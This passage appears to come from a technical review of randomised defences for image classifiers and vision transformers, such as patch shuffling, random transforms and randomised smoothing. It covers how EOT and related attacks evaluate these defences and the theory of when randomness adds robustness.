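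Dropping patches slightly complicates the attack because a dropped patch does not affect the output, so its pixels have zero gradient and do not change in that step. At a drop rate of 10%, an attacker who uses one random draw per step leaves about a tenth of the image unchanged in each step. With ten draws per step, the chance that a given patch is dropped in all ten is one in ten billion.

Gu and colleagues gave two arguments against averaging, both about attackers who query the model. Neither applies to an attacker who has the weights, because backpropagation gives exact gradients even for highly non-linear models and requires no queries to the real system.

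### The Barrage of Random Transforms

After 2018, some designers responded by adding more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues introduced the Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies randomly selected image transformations, including noise, blurring, colour changes, cropping and JPEG compression, in a random order and at random strengths. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

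Some of these transformations have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a small change to a number usually doesn't change its rounded value. Raff and colleagues therefore trained small networks to approximate the transformations, and their attack computed gradients through these networks.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defence, whose original code was not public, and compared several ways of computing the gradient. They used Imagenette with a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps of EOT. The table shows accuracy for a nearly complete version of the defence and for one limited to differentiable transformations.

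| Gradient of the transformations | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| From imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Ignored, as if the image had not changed | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, otherwise from imitations | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Attacks that used the imitation networks were less effective than attacks that ignored the transformations. A likely cause is that each output pixel of an imitation depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, whereas cropping can move part of a picture much further. The original test therefore measured the quality of the imitations as much as the strength of the defence.

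### When plain averaging is too weak

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They used only differentiable transformations and searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest robust accuracy. The table compares attacks on the resulting defence, with perturbations of up to 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
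|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Their improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

An evaluator who stopped at ordinary EOT would have reported 70.8% robust accuracy on Imagenette, even though the attack was adaptive and had exact gradients. The improved attack made three changes:

1. It averages the model's raw class scores over the draws before computing the loss, where ordinary EOT averages the separate losses. The loss is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one.
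2. It halves the part of the gradient that passes through the network's processing blocks, which gives more weight to the connections that bypass them.
3. It combines several running averages of earlier gradients, so that each step also uses information from previous draws.

The third change alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the first two together reduced it to 51%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the results to the variance of the gradient estimates. Ordinary EOT had the highest variance of the methods they compared, and the more successful attacks had lower variance. Even the improved attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off. Vision transformers also have connections that bypass their blocks, so all three changes could be tried on patch permutation with little adjustment.

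AutoAttack did worse than plain EOT on both datasets. One reason, as in the tests of ReiT, is that most of its component attacks stop the first time the model outputs a wrong label. AutoAttack's mode for random models did even worse on Imagenette, leaving accuracy at 88.6%.

The defence kept some robustness on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary model scored zero under attack. But an adversarially trained model without randomness had higher robust accuracy (45.3%) and higher clean accuracy (81.9%). Combining adversarial training with the random transformations gave 41.3% robust accuracy. On Imagenette the combination reached only 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for adversarial training alone. The researchers suggest that their attack was too weak to produce good training examples in the 50 steps they could feasibly run.

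### Attacks with no averaging at all

While Sitawarin's group found that EOT could be too weak, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that it was often unnecessary. They took five defences that earlier researchers had broken using averaging and repeated the attacks with a single draw per step. The original attacks had all succeeded on 100% of images. The table gives the number of gradient computations per image (steps multiplied by draws per step).

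| Defence | Computations with averaging | Computations without averaging | Success without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection with random noise | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The attack that Xie and colleagues had called computationally impossible needed 200 gradient computations, no more than an ordinary attack on an undefended model might use.

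The fourth defence in the table is not random, as the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* acknowledges. It keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the model's output jump erratically as the image changes. Attackers had used averaging to smooth these jumps. The fifth shows no saving in computation either, so the argument that averaging is wasteful depends on the first three.

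An attack with one draw per step can work because it averages over the draws from successive steps. In the example above, one draw gives the right sign for 60% of colour values, so the other 40% move the wrong way. If all values matter equally, the step has a fifth of the net effect of a perfect step. The errors differ from draw to draw and partly cancel over many small steps, while progress in the shared direction accumulates. For most of the defences, Gao and colleagues ran the attack with smaller steps than the original.

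The step size for resizing and padding stayed at 0.1. That is larger than the whole permitted range of 16/255 (0.063), so every step would push each colour value to one edge of its range and erase the effect of earlier steps. If the published setting is accurate, a gradient from one random draw was often enough to fool the model on other draws, so the draws must have had very similar weaknesses.

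EOT becomes useful when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 that classified each image by majority vote over 500 copies with added Gaussian noise. The attacker tried to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. At a noise level of 0.5, half the full range of a colour value, 100 steps of EOT with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw each used the same number of gradient computations and succeeded on 34.8%. Against a milder defence that injected various kinds of noise, ten steps with ten draws each and 100 steps with one draw each both succeeded almost every time.

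Patch permutation at rates of 1% to 10% is probably one of the milder defences. It barely affected ViT-small's clean accuracy, so the shuffles can rarely have changed the model's output much on ordinary images. Projected gradient descent with one new shuffle per step would therefore be a sensible first attack. An even simpler attack would be to generate adversarial examples with the shuffling switched off and test them on the defended model.

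### Computing costs and query costs

A defence that forces an attacker to average 30 gradients makes the attack take 30 times as much computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that this does not count as robustness. An adversarial example that takes ten seconds to find instead of one still exists, and an attacker with the weights can search for it privately.

A defender can charge for queries, limit them or look for suspicious patterns in them. Gao and colleagues accept that random defences make attacks harder for someone with few queries or limited knowledge of the transformations, but such an attacker, they add, could work out how the system transforms images and average over the transformations on another machine, unless the defender keeps changing their range. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers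 and Hinders Evaluators*, also accept that randomness increases robustness to query attacks. They regard this as partly a problem, because evaluators use query attacks to check whether a defence is merely hiding its gradients.

### Submitting the same image again

Randomness can also help an attacker. Lucas and colleagues consider someone who needs only one wrong answer and can try as often as necessary, for example to get a forbidden picture past a filter. Such a person doesn't have to compute gradients or improve the image. If a random model classifies an image correctly with probability *p* on each try, it does so on all of *N* independent tries with probability

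$$p^N .$$

A model that is right 98% of the time on a given image has a 36% chance of surviving 50 attempts (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Average accuracy does not measure how vulnerable a randomised model is to repeated submissions of the same image. A model could have 98% accuracy because it is right on 98% of draws for every image, or because it is always right on 98 images out of 100 and always wrong on the other two. If each image is submitted 50 times and a single misclassification counts as a failure, the first model's accuracy would fall to 36%, while the second's would stay at 98%. An evaluator has to submit each image several times to tell them apart.

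With a fixed random seed, the model always gives the same answer for the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. This helps on average over many images, but it can fail for a particular image. If a randomised model classifies an image correctly on 98% of draws, about one seed in 50 gives the wrong answer, and if the model is fixed to that seed, the attacker succeeds every time.

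Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each test image through the model and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. The random version became less accurate as the number of attempts rose and did worse than the fixed-seed version at every vote size, including the original method's 100 copies.

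Taking a majority vote over more draws reduces the damage from repeated attempts. If a single draw is right 80% of the time and only two classes are in contention, a model that uses one draw per prediction will almost never be right on all 50 attempts. A majority vote over 11 draws is right 98.8% of the time and has about a 56% chance of being right on all 50. With 101 draws, the risk practically disappears. But voting also reduces the randomness in the model's answers that hinders query attacks. It also multiplies the computation needed for each prediction, whereas patch permutation, as Gu and colleagues proposed it, needs only one pass through the model.

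### Fixing the random seed

Lucas and colleagues tested how much randomness itself contributes to a defence. For each of three defences, they built a version that uses the same random numbers for every prediction, then ran projected gradient descent against both this version and the original on CIFAR-10.

Randomised smoothing was equally robust with a random or a fixed seed once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image. The benefit came from combining several predictions made near the original image, but fixing the seed removes the method's mathematical guarantee. The next defence adds noise and then shifts the image slightly towards one that is more typical according to the model. Its random and fixed-seed versions were almost equally robust, even with one noisy copy.

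Diffusion purification showed a clearer difference. This defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The aim is to remove the adversarial changes along with the noise. Lucas and colleagues also had the defence cycle through a short list of random seeds.

| Noise used | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same every time | 67% |
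| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| Fresh every time | 88% |

Cycling through three fixed noise patterns gave as much robustness as using fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning process, which is consistent with the 67% result. That result is not consistent with their broader claim that a deterministic version loses no robustness, since robustness fell by 21 points.

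Those 21 points have two possible explanations. Changing the noise may leave fewer perturbations that work, or it may only make them harder for the attack to find. The result for three patterns favours the second explanation. An attacker who knows all three patterns could average their gradients to get the exact gradient of the defence's average behaviour. Lucas and colleagues do not describe such an attack on the cycling versions, but running one would directly test which explanation is right.

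A fixed seed also makes a brute-force check possible. Lucas and colleagues choose one to six directions in which to change an image, test a grid of points along them and compare the results with those of a gradient attack limited to the same directions. With nine positions in each of six directions, the grid has up to 531,441 points. If the grid contains adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, the defence is probably obscuring its gradients.

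Researchers compared projected gradient descent with a grid search on a network defended by *k*-winners-take-all and on an undefended one. For each network, they took all the images that any of their methods had found to be vulnerable, and measured the share that each method found by itself. On the undefended network, one run of projected gradient descent found 92% of them and the grid found 98%. On the defended network, the gradient attack found only 63%, while the grid still found 95%. This comparison would be unreliable on a model that changes with every prediction, because a grid point could be adversarial on one random draw and harmless on the next.

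### Tests on transformers

Gu and colleagues did not test an attacker who had the weights. No later paper, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have tested patch permutation or patch dropping with EOT, though a few studies of transformers ran similar tests.

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used EOT against several kinds of image preprocessing, with 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. It reports that the attacked images remained adversarial under all of them except cropping and rescaling. EOT had already defeated cropping and rescaling on a convolutional network in 2018, so the exception may be due to the attack's settings rather than the transformer. *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) describes EOT for a transformer that multiplies values in its layers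 by random factors. Neither study shuffles or drops patches.

Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, let each block of a transformer process only some of the tokens. They tested the model with 12 adversarial attacks and found it more robust than an ordinary DeiT. The method resembles patch dropping, except that the selection is random only during training. In use, a learned rule picks the tokens, so the model gives the same answer every time and an attack has no randomness to average over.

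Some recent papers treat an attacker's need for EOT as protection in itself, much as Xie and colleagues did in 2018. *STRAP-ViT* claims that random selection among its transformations prevents EOT from making an adversarial patch immune to them. EOT averages over such random selections, so this claim would need support from a test with many draws per step.

Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, defend transformers that save computation by discarding unimportant tokens. An attacker can alter an image so that such a model keeps more tokens and runs more slowly. On a DeiT-Small, the attack raised the number of operations per prediction from 3.12 to 3.98 billion. Their defence randomly resizes the image, smooths it and applies JPEG compression, which reduced the number to 3.26 billion. Accuracy on clean images fell from 83.5% to 76.5%.

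Goyal and colleagues write that an attacker who knew the defence would need EOT, which would take much more computation, but they did not run such an attack. The attack might not take very much computation, because the defence always keeps the image centred and only scales it by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. A picture 224 pixels wide can therefore take only about 45 different sizes, and the attacker could average over all of them. For the JPEG step, the attacker could use a smooth approximation, as Sitawarin and colleagues did for the non-differentiable transformations in their defence.

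### What a sound test would report

Robust accuracy under EOT depends heavily on the number of draws per step. Guesmi and Shafique attacked their random filters with 5, 10 and 20 draws. Raising the number from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.3 points of that drop came between 10 and 20 draws, so accuracy had not levelled off by 20. The two draws per step used on ReiT were probably far too few to show its true robustness.

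Anyone testing patch permutation should therefore report the number of steps, the step size and the number of draws per step, and increase each until accuracy stops falling. They should also compare settings with the same total number of gradient computations, as Gao and colleagues do, because the best balance between steps and draws varies between defences. Using EOT isn't enough to make a test convincing, since Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences, nearly all of which had already undergone some kind of adaptive evaluation.

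The rule for counting an attack as successful matters just as much. Researchers have used at least four rules for random models, and they can give opposite results for the same image. The table shows the chance of recording a success under each rule for one altered image that fools the model on 80% of random draws and another that fools it on 20%. The calculation assumes that the model's wrong answers are all the same class.

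| Rule for a successful attack | Fools 80% of draws | Fools 20% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a single fresh draw | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong ten times out of ten | 11% | 0% |
| Wrong in a majority vote of 500 draws | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong at least once in ten attempts | 100% | 89% |

The choice of rule should match how the system will be used. If it makes one prediction per image, the single-draw rule gives its expected accuracy, and evaluators should average over repeated runs. Sitawarin and colleagues created each adversarial image once, classified it with ten different seeds and reported a 95% confidence interval. If users can resubmit an image, the last rule is more realistic. If the system combines predictions by voting, the test has to use the same number of votes.

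The report should also include a fixed-seed control, in which the evaluator draws one shuffle, uses it for every image and reveals it to the attacker. This produces a deterministic transformer with a few patches out of position, so projected gradient descent should defeat it almost completely, and Square Attack should work again. Any extra accuracy in the random version must then come from the changing draws. If that extra accuracy shrinks as the attacker averages more draws, the shuffling was mainly obstructing the attack. If it levels off well above zero, some of the protection may be real.

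These attacks do not require unusual resources. An attack with 1,000 steps and 20 draws per step on 1,000 images needs 20 million gradient computations. DeiT-Small uses about 4.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per prediction, and computing a gradient takes roughly three times as many. A graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second could finish the attack in about three hours.

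## Theory of the trade-off between accuracy and protection

A random defence can disturb an attack only by changing the model's outputs, and the same changes cause mistakes on ordinary images. Gao and colleagues concluded that training a model to cope with a defence's randomness also removes the protection. They proved this for a simple artificial task, but the protection in their proof comes from not counting the images that the model misclassifies before the attack. Others have proved that choosing randomly between several classifiers can be more robust than using any one of them, provided no single perturbation fools them all. Mild patch shuffling probably does not meet this condition.

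### A model that ignores the randomness

Let *F* be a classifier and *t*_θ the transformation that the defence applies for a random draw θ. Gao and colleagues call the classifier invariant if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)\quad\text{for every image } x \text{ and every draw } \theta .$$

If an altered image x̂ fools the model when the defence is off, invariance means that *F*(*t*_θ(x̂)) = *F*(x̂), so the image also fools the defended model on every random draw. An attacker can therefore ignore the defence. Defenders move the model towards invariance when they retrain it on shuffled or noisy images to restore its clean accuracy. The blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes such training as teaching the model to ignore the defence.

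The definition of invariance covers altered images as well as ordinary ones, and training on ordinary images does not guarantee invariance on altered ones. In diffusion purification, a cleaning step that turned every adversarial image back into the original would correct the labels of adversarial images without changing those of ordinary ones. It would therefore give protection, whereas Gao and colleagues argue that a perfect cleaning step would restore full invariance and so give none. They themselves recommend that future defences confine the variation to adversarial inputs.

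Invariance also concerns labels, not scores, so an invariant model can still slow down an attacker who compares scores.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

Gao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a task in which each "image" is a single number *x*. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and *x* is normally distributed around its class label with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier outputs the sign of *x*. It is correct with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

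The attacker can move *x* by up to ε and always moves it towards the other class. The classifier then stays correct with probability Φ(1 − ε), which is 69.1% for ε = 0.5.

The defence adds a random number θ to *x*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. This shifts all inputs to the right by 1 on average and also makes them noisier. If the classifier answers +1 whenever *x* + θ exceeds a threshold *k*, its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy over all images are

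$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{k}{\sqrt2}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2-k}{\sqrt2}\right)\right], \qquad \tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{k-\epsilon}{\sqrt2}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2-k-\epsilon}{\sqrt2}\right)\right].$$

Retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 1, the best position for the shifted inputs. Finally, the defender can take a majority vote over many draws, which cancels the noise and gives the same answers as the undefended classifier. The results with ε = 0.5 are as follows.

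| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy among images first classified correctly | Robust accuracy over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Defended, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Defended and retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robust accuracy among images first classified correctly. By that measure, the defence gains 3.5 percentage points, but retraining and voting then remove the gain. Over all images, the defence loses 8.2 points, and retraining and voting recover that loss.

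Out of 1,000 images, the undefended classifier gets 841 right and the attacker flips 150 of them, leaving 691 correct. The defended classifier gets 711 right and the attacker flips 102, leaving 609 correct. The defended classifier misclassifies many of the vulnerable images before any attack, so attacks on them no longer count as successes.

The same effect appears without any randomness, so a badly placed threshold can look like a defence. If the defence always adds 1 and the threshold stays at 0, robust accuracy among images classified correctly before the attack is 84.1%, higher than for the undefended classifier. Clean accuracy is 73.9%, and robust accuracy over all images is 62.1%.

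Gao and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They write that these defences add no inherent robustness and that the robustness researchers observe comes from errors the defences introduce. Counting all the images strengthens their case against the defences, but it also means that retraining had no real protection to remove.

### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem concerns the probability that the defended classifier agrees with the undefended one. As the defender raises this probability to preserve accuracy, the robustness that the defence provides strictly decreases. The proof relies on four assumptions:

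- The defence only adds θ to the input, and the classifier only compares the result with a threshold.
- Retraining only moves the threshold.
- The defender adds majority voting after retraining and uses a large number of votes.
- θ has mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker's budget is ε = 1.

With ε = 1, the two terms in the formula for robust accuracy over all images always add up to 1. Robust accuracy over all images is therefore exactly 50% for every threshold, and voting does not change it. Among images first classified correctly, it is

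$$\frac{0.5}{\text{clean accuracy}},$$

so it must fall whenever clean accuracy rises. The formula gives 59.4% for the undefended classifier, 70.4% for the defended one and 65.8% after retraining. (The paper's appendix also gives 67.7% for the second figure, apparently by mistake.)

A larger budget produces a real trade-off. With ε = 1.5, robust accuracy over all images is 30.9% undefended, 39.1% defended, 36.2% after retraining and 30.9% with voting. The noise now helps by either measure, and restoring accuracy removes the benefit. But this budget is three quarters of the distance between the centres of the two classes, and a classifier that always predicted +1 would score 50%, which is higher than all four results.

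The task also has only one dimension, so every random draw is vulnerable to the same push towards the other class. Randomness cannot make the attacker unsure of the direction, whereas it might for an image with 150,528 colour values. The theorem does not cover tasks with more than two classes, retraining that changes the features a model uses, or attackers with few queries.

Gao and colleagues limit their claims to random transformations of the input, although they expect the claims to extend to other random defences. Patch permutation counts as a transformation of the input, since it is equivalent to moving patches of the image, but attention perturbation does not.

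### Fine-tuning on Imagenette

Gao and colleagues also looked for the trade-off in real networks. They added one of two defences to a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of Imagenette test images correctly. The first was a small version of the Barrage of Random Transforms, with one to six transformations. The second added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.50 on the 0–1 colour scale. They attacked each defended model before and after fine-tuning it on transformed images for 30 epochs. The attacks used 200 steps and a budget of 8/255, and each prediction was a majority vote over 500 draws.

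With the random transformations, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, an attacker could hardly ever force a chosen wrong class before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards. Stopping the fine-tuning early did not help, because with the random transformations most of the protection disappeared before the model had regained most of its accuracy.

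In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker tried to make a ResNet-110 predict one particular class, averaging 20 draws at each of 100 steps.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
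| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so before fine-tuning the models performed close to chance at the three higher noise levels. The attacker unsurprisingly could not make them predict a chosen class, which hardly counts as protection. The comparison has the same weakness as the two-class example.

The fine-tuned models also kept some resistance to attack. As the noise increased, attack success fell from 63.1% to 12.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 56.7%. Part of this resistance may come from the weights. Gao and colleagues found that attacks on models trained with more noise produced smoother perturbations, which is a sign of smoother gradients.

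The Imagenette attacks used only one random draw per step. When the randomness strongly disturbs a model, its gradients are noisier, so the same attack is weaker against it. The experiments show that fine-tuning makes a standard attack easier, but they don't show whether it creates more adversarial examples.

### Sensitivity to patch order

The invariance argument applies directly to patch permutation. A transformer without positional embeddings is fully invariant to patch shuffling, and models that depend only weakly on patch order are nearly invariant.

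However, the loss of accuracy and the protection shrink at different rates. In the earlier query attack example, the margin varied with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the attacker needed 200 pairs of queries to judge one step. An ordinary image with a margin of 0.2 is ten standard deviations from being misclassified, so this variation practically never changes its predicted label. If training halves the variation, clean accuracy stays the same, but the attacker needs only 50 pairs. Shuffling can therefore slow down query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, as Gu and colleagues found.

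This protection is weak because an attacker can average out the randomness, either by sending more queries or by using the model's weights to run it privately. When Ren and colleagues shuffled more patches in training, the squared change in the class token fell to about a quarter of its original value. If the scores vary in proportion to the class token, an attacker would need only about a quarter as many queries for the same precision.

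Two defences from 2026 avoid fresh randomness for this reason. *ADS-C* (2026) protects classifiers against people who train copies on their outputs. It alters the outputs in a fixed way for each input, on the grounds that anyone can undo fresh randomness by repeating a query. That claim is slightly too strong, because averaging the repeated outputs recovers the defended model's mean output, which may differ from the original model's output. However, the mean is usually what an attacker needs.

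*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) distorts the scores that query attackers rely on. Its random version can return either of two values for the same image, and an attacker who has seen both knows which one to minimise. If the two are equally likely, the attacker needs three queries on average to see both, one for the first value and two more for the other, although the paper's formula gives five. The default version is therefore deterministic.

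### Why fine-tuning seemed to increase protection

In tests by Gu and colleagues, fine-tuning ViT-small raised the failure rate of Square Attack from 92.6% to 98.4% at equal clean accuracy, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. On 1,000 images, this difference of 5.8 points is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes an attacker who knows the defence and can optimise against its average behaviour. But the increase still needs an explanation, since fine-tuning should also make the scores steadier.

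The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuned model used stronger randomness. Gu and colleagues do not report its level, but patch permutation had already matched the undefended model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so there was little accuracy to recover at the original setting. If each misplaced patch shifts the margin independently, moving 20 patches instead of two makes the variance ten times as large. Even if fine-tuning halves the effect of each patch, the variance is still 2.5 times its original value, and an attacker needs 2.5 times as many queries. Fine-tuning would then have reduced the effect of each misplaced patch, as Gao and colleagues expect, while allowing the defender to move more patches.

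The two figures may also come from different defences, because Gu and colleagues do not say which of their three methods they used for the fine-tuned model. Attention perturbation already had a failure rate of 95.4% without fine-tuning, so it would have needed a smaller improvement.

The attack's limit of 100 steps makes the increase hard to interpret. If averaging needed 1,000 queries before fine-tuning and 2,500 afterwards, both numbers would exceed what this test allows, but an attacker with 10,000 queries would have enough in either case.

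Fine-tuning could also have improved the weights themselves, or made the scores steadier on ordinary images but not on altered ones. The second possibility would be the kind of separation that Gao and colleagues recommend. Three tests would help to distinguish these explanations:

1. Run the fine-tuned model at the original level of randomness. If the failure rate falls below its value before fine-tuning, the gain came from stronger randomness.
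2. Switch the randomness off and repeat the attack. Any remaining protection comes from the weights.
3. Allow 10,000 queries with averaging. If the gain disappears, the defence had only made the search longer.

### Mixing two classifiers

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable view of randomness in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They treat the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker, and prove that for any deterministic two-class classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers performs better when each defence faces its own best attack. The mixture mostly uses the original classifier and sometimes switches to a second, which is the best response to attacks on the first.

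A small example illustrates this. An attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which protects five of these points but exposes four others, leaving seven vulnerable. The mixture uses each classifier half the time. Two of the original attacks always succeed against it, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time, so the expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

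The theorem assumes that the attacker is penalised for each point moved or for the distance moved. Pinot and colleagues justify this penalty as a limit on the attacker's resources. Most robustness tests impose no such penalty on attackers who stay within the perturbation budget. Pinot and colleagues found that, without the penalty, the defender could do nothing to reduce the damage in a one-dimensional example with two bell curves, similar to the one Gao and colleagues later used.

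In experiments on CIFAR-10, a mixture used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network 20% of the time. Its clean accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for adversarial training alone, but its accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks was 55%, compared with 42%.

These figures suggest that the attack on the mixture was too weak. If the first network was as robust as the adversarially trained baseline, an attacker could ignore the second network completely and still reduce the mixture's accuracy to at most

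$$0.8\times 42\% + 0.2\times 100\% = 53.6\% .$$

With the largest Euclidean budget, the same calculation gives at most 48%, but Pinot and colleagues report 53%. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) later broke this defence with an attack designed for such mixtures, and concluded that earlier adaptive attacks had overestimated the robustness of random mixtures.

### The condition for randomness to help

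In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) found the exact condition under which a random choice between classifiers outperforms the best of them. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two classifiers on an image, but needs a different perturbation for each. If the defender picks one at random with equal probability, the attacker has to guess which, and guesses correctly half the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare this to matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses.

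For one image, they define the matching penny gap π as the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool individually, minus the largest share that one perturbation can fool at once. In this example it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the adversarial risk *R* is the error rate over all images under the best attack, then

$$R(\text{random choice}) = \text{average } R \text{ of the classifiers} - \text{average } \pi \text{ over the images}.$$

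Choosing a classifier at random beats using the best single classifier only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the classifiers' average risk and the lowest risk among them. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived upper and lower bounds on the risk of such ensembles. If an attacker can always fool any one of *M* equally likely classifiers but never two at once, accuracy under attack is 1 − 1/*M*, or 75% for four classifiers.

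In the two-bell-curve task, each value of θ gives a classifier with a different threshold, and the same push fools every vulnerable classifier. The gap is therefore zero, which rules out the only mechanism through which randomness could help. Randomness can only replace the best threshold with an average of good and bad ones. This explains why the retrained defence reached 63.8% over all images while the undefended classifier reached 69.1%.

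Each arrangement of patches also gives a slightly different classifier. If the model relies little on patch order, these classifiers behave almost identically and share most of their adversarial examples, so the gap is probably small. Researchers could estimate the gap with the fixed-seed control. With ideal attacks, the average gap equals the difference in robust accuracy between the random and fixed versions, counted over all images and averaged over many fixed arrangements. With real attacks, this estimate is likely to be too high, because the changing arrangements also interfere with the search for adversarial examples.

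Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, in two-class tasks, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. The deterministic classifier answers +1 whenever the random classifier's probability of answering +1 exceeds a suitable threshold. Calculating this probability for patch permutation would require running the model on a very large number of patch arrangements, so the random version may still need less computation.

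*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a limited number of fixed draws can replace fresh noise with little change in the error rate under attack. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. However, fixed draws would lose the extra protection that fresh noise gives against query attacks.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) notes that randomised classifiers cannot achieve a lower error rate than deterministic ones on unaltered inputs.

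### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a random classifier can beat every deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points in a ring, each from a different class. The attacker can move each point into a region that the next point can also reach, and into another that the previous one can.

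A deterministic classifier must choose one of two classes in each shared region. A point is safe only if the classifier chooses its class in both of its regions, so two neighbours can never both be safe. At most two of the five points can therefore be safe, and the adversarial risk is at least 3/5. A random classifier can choose each class half the time in every shared region. It is then right half the time wherever the attacker moves a point, which lowers the risk to 1/2.

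With two classes, neighbouring points in such a ring would have to alternate between the classes, so the ring would have an even number of points. A deterministic classifier could then protect every second point and do as well as the random classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct other multi-class examples in which the advantage of randomness approaches 1/2.

These examples depend on points from different classes being so close that their perturbation ranges overlap. For two photographs to overlap at a budget of 8/255, they would have to differ by no more than 16/255 in every colour value. Photographs of different objects almost always differ by more than that in at least one value. If no two images in a dataset overlap in this way, the best deterministic classifier and the best random one both have zero adversarial risk on that dataset. Any benefit from randomisation on ImageNet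 would have to come from the limits of the classifiers that people can train.

### Independent subproblems

Gao and colleagues want researchers to keep pursuing randomised defences. They suggest dividing a task into independent subproblems, each of which the model can solve well alone, and choosing between them at random. A speech system could recognise a keyword from different frequency bands, and a vision system could use different sensors, separate parts of the image, or models that do not share adversarial examples. An attacker would then have to succeed on all the subproblems at once, and the matching penny gap is large in that case.

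For a vision transformer, the defender could divide the patches into four fixed groups and classify each image from one group chosen at random. How much this would help depends on the kind of attack:

| Limit on the attacker | Effect of four separate groups |
|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the whole change | An equal split leaves half of the original length for each group |
| Largest change to any colour value | No reduction, because the attacker can use the full budget in every group |
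| One altered patch | The model does not see the altered patch in three predictions out of four |

Separating the patches would therefore give little protection against the usual attack, which can change each colour value by up to 8/255, unless the groups had different weaknesses for some other reason.

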